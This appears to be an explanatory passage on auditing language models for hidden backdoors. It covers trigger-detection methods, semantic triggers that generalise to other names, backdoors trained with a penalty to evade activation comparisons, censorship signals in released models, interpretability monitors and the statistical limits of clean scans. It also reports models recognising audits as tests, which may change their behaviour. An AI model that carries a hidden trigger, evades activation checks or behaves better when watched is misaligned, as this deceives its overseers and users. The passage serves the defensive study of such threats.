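The largest singular value of M, σ₁, should fall if a trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism. The researchers divided σ₁ with the candidate trigger by σ₁ without it. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and retained nearly all the planted triggers. However, their description of the method gives a cut-off of 0.70, so the result needs repeating with a threshold fixed in advance.

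An auditor may set off a trigger based on meaning without finding the name it was meant to respond to. Hughes and colleagues trained one Llama model to react to various names for Joe Biden, but it also reacted to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97 per cent of the time. Another backdoor made models write negatively about Elon Musk whenever a prompt concerned him, even without an inserted phrase. Trying tokens one by one won't help an auditor find this backdoor unless they already suspect the target.

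Hughes and colleagues also trained backdoors with a penalty for any change in activations or output probabilities on ordinary prompts, as an attacker would to evade a comparison with the base model. The penalty's effect depended on the behaviour. Excluding the 8-billion-parameter models, which stopped working properly, backdoors that produced negative answers still worked on about 68 per cent of triggered prompts. Those that suppressed refusals worked on about 9 per cent, down from 39 per cent without the penalty. The experiment measured whether the backdoors still worked, not whether they escaped detection. Still, it suggests that training a backdoor to evade activation comparisons does not always disable it.

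### Models that people use

Scanning a public model usually means scanning its files for malware, which Microsoft distinguishes from looking for a backdoor in the weights. Malicious code in a model file can run as soon as someone loads the model, and ordinary security software can search for it. A backdoor is part of the weights, so a model can pass a malware scan and still contain one. Microsoft offers malware scanning for prominent models on its Foundry platform, but it presents the backdoor scanner as research toward a practical tool.

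*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* tested two released Chinese models for political censorship, using 518 groups of ten prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, the group on politically sensitive topics scored 4 to 5 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. In DeepSeek-7B, it scored only 1 to 2 above, and no relevant group reached the top ten. A Llama 2 model tested in the same way showed no such effect on these topics. The censorship signal was weak compared with that of triggers planted in the study's other models, which scored between 7 and 205 on one of its two measures. Comparisons of commercial models' weights and answers have also revealed undocumented habits, such as a tendency to use emoji or tables, but no secret trigger.

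Developers can examine their own models more closely. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the report published with the model, includes a check on the model's internal activity during automated audits. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a decision. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports that 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored at least 6 out of 10, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, the system card gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changes the model's behaviour.

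That matters for any audit based on a model's answers, since a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. But these figures compare finished models, so they don't isolate the effect of a late fine-tune. They also cover only the situations in the audit, which may never include a backdoor's trigger.

Monitors that run while people use a model don't depend on the auditor's choice of prompts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's interest in such monitors is growing partly because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may reveal less. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

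None of these audits and scans confirmed a hidden backdoor in a widely used language model. This is weak evidence that there are none, because the published tests covered few released models and focused mostly on models that researchers had built. A real backdoor could also be hard to confirm, because the auditor would need a working trigger to demonstrate it and evidence of intent to distinguish it from a side effect of training.

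A clean result, even from a good scanner, may be only weak evidence that a model has no backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner detected one kind of backdoor in 36 of 41 cases. Suppose that one model in 100 has a backdoor. If every backdoor were of that kind, a clean scan would reduce the chance that a given model has one from 1 per cent to about 0.12 per cent. If only one backdoor in five were of that kind and the scanner missed all the others, the chance would fall only to about 0.83 per cent.
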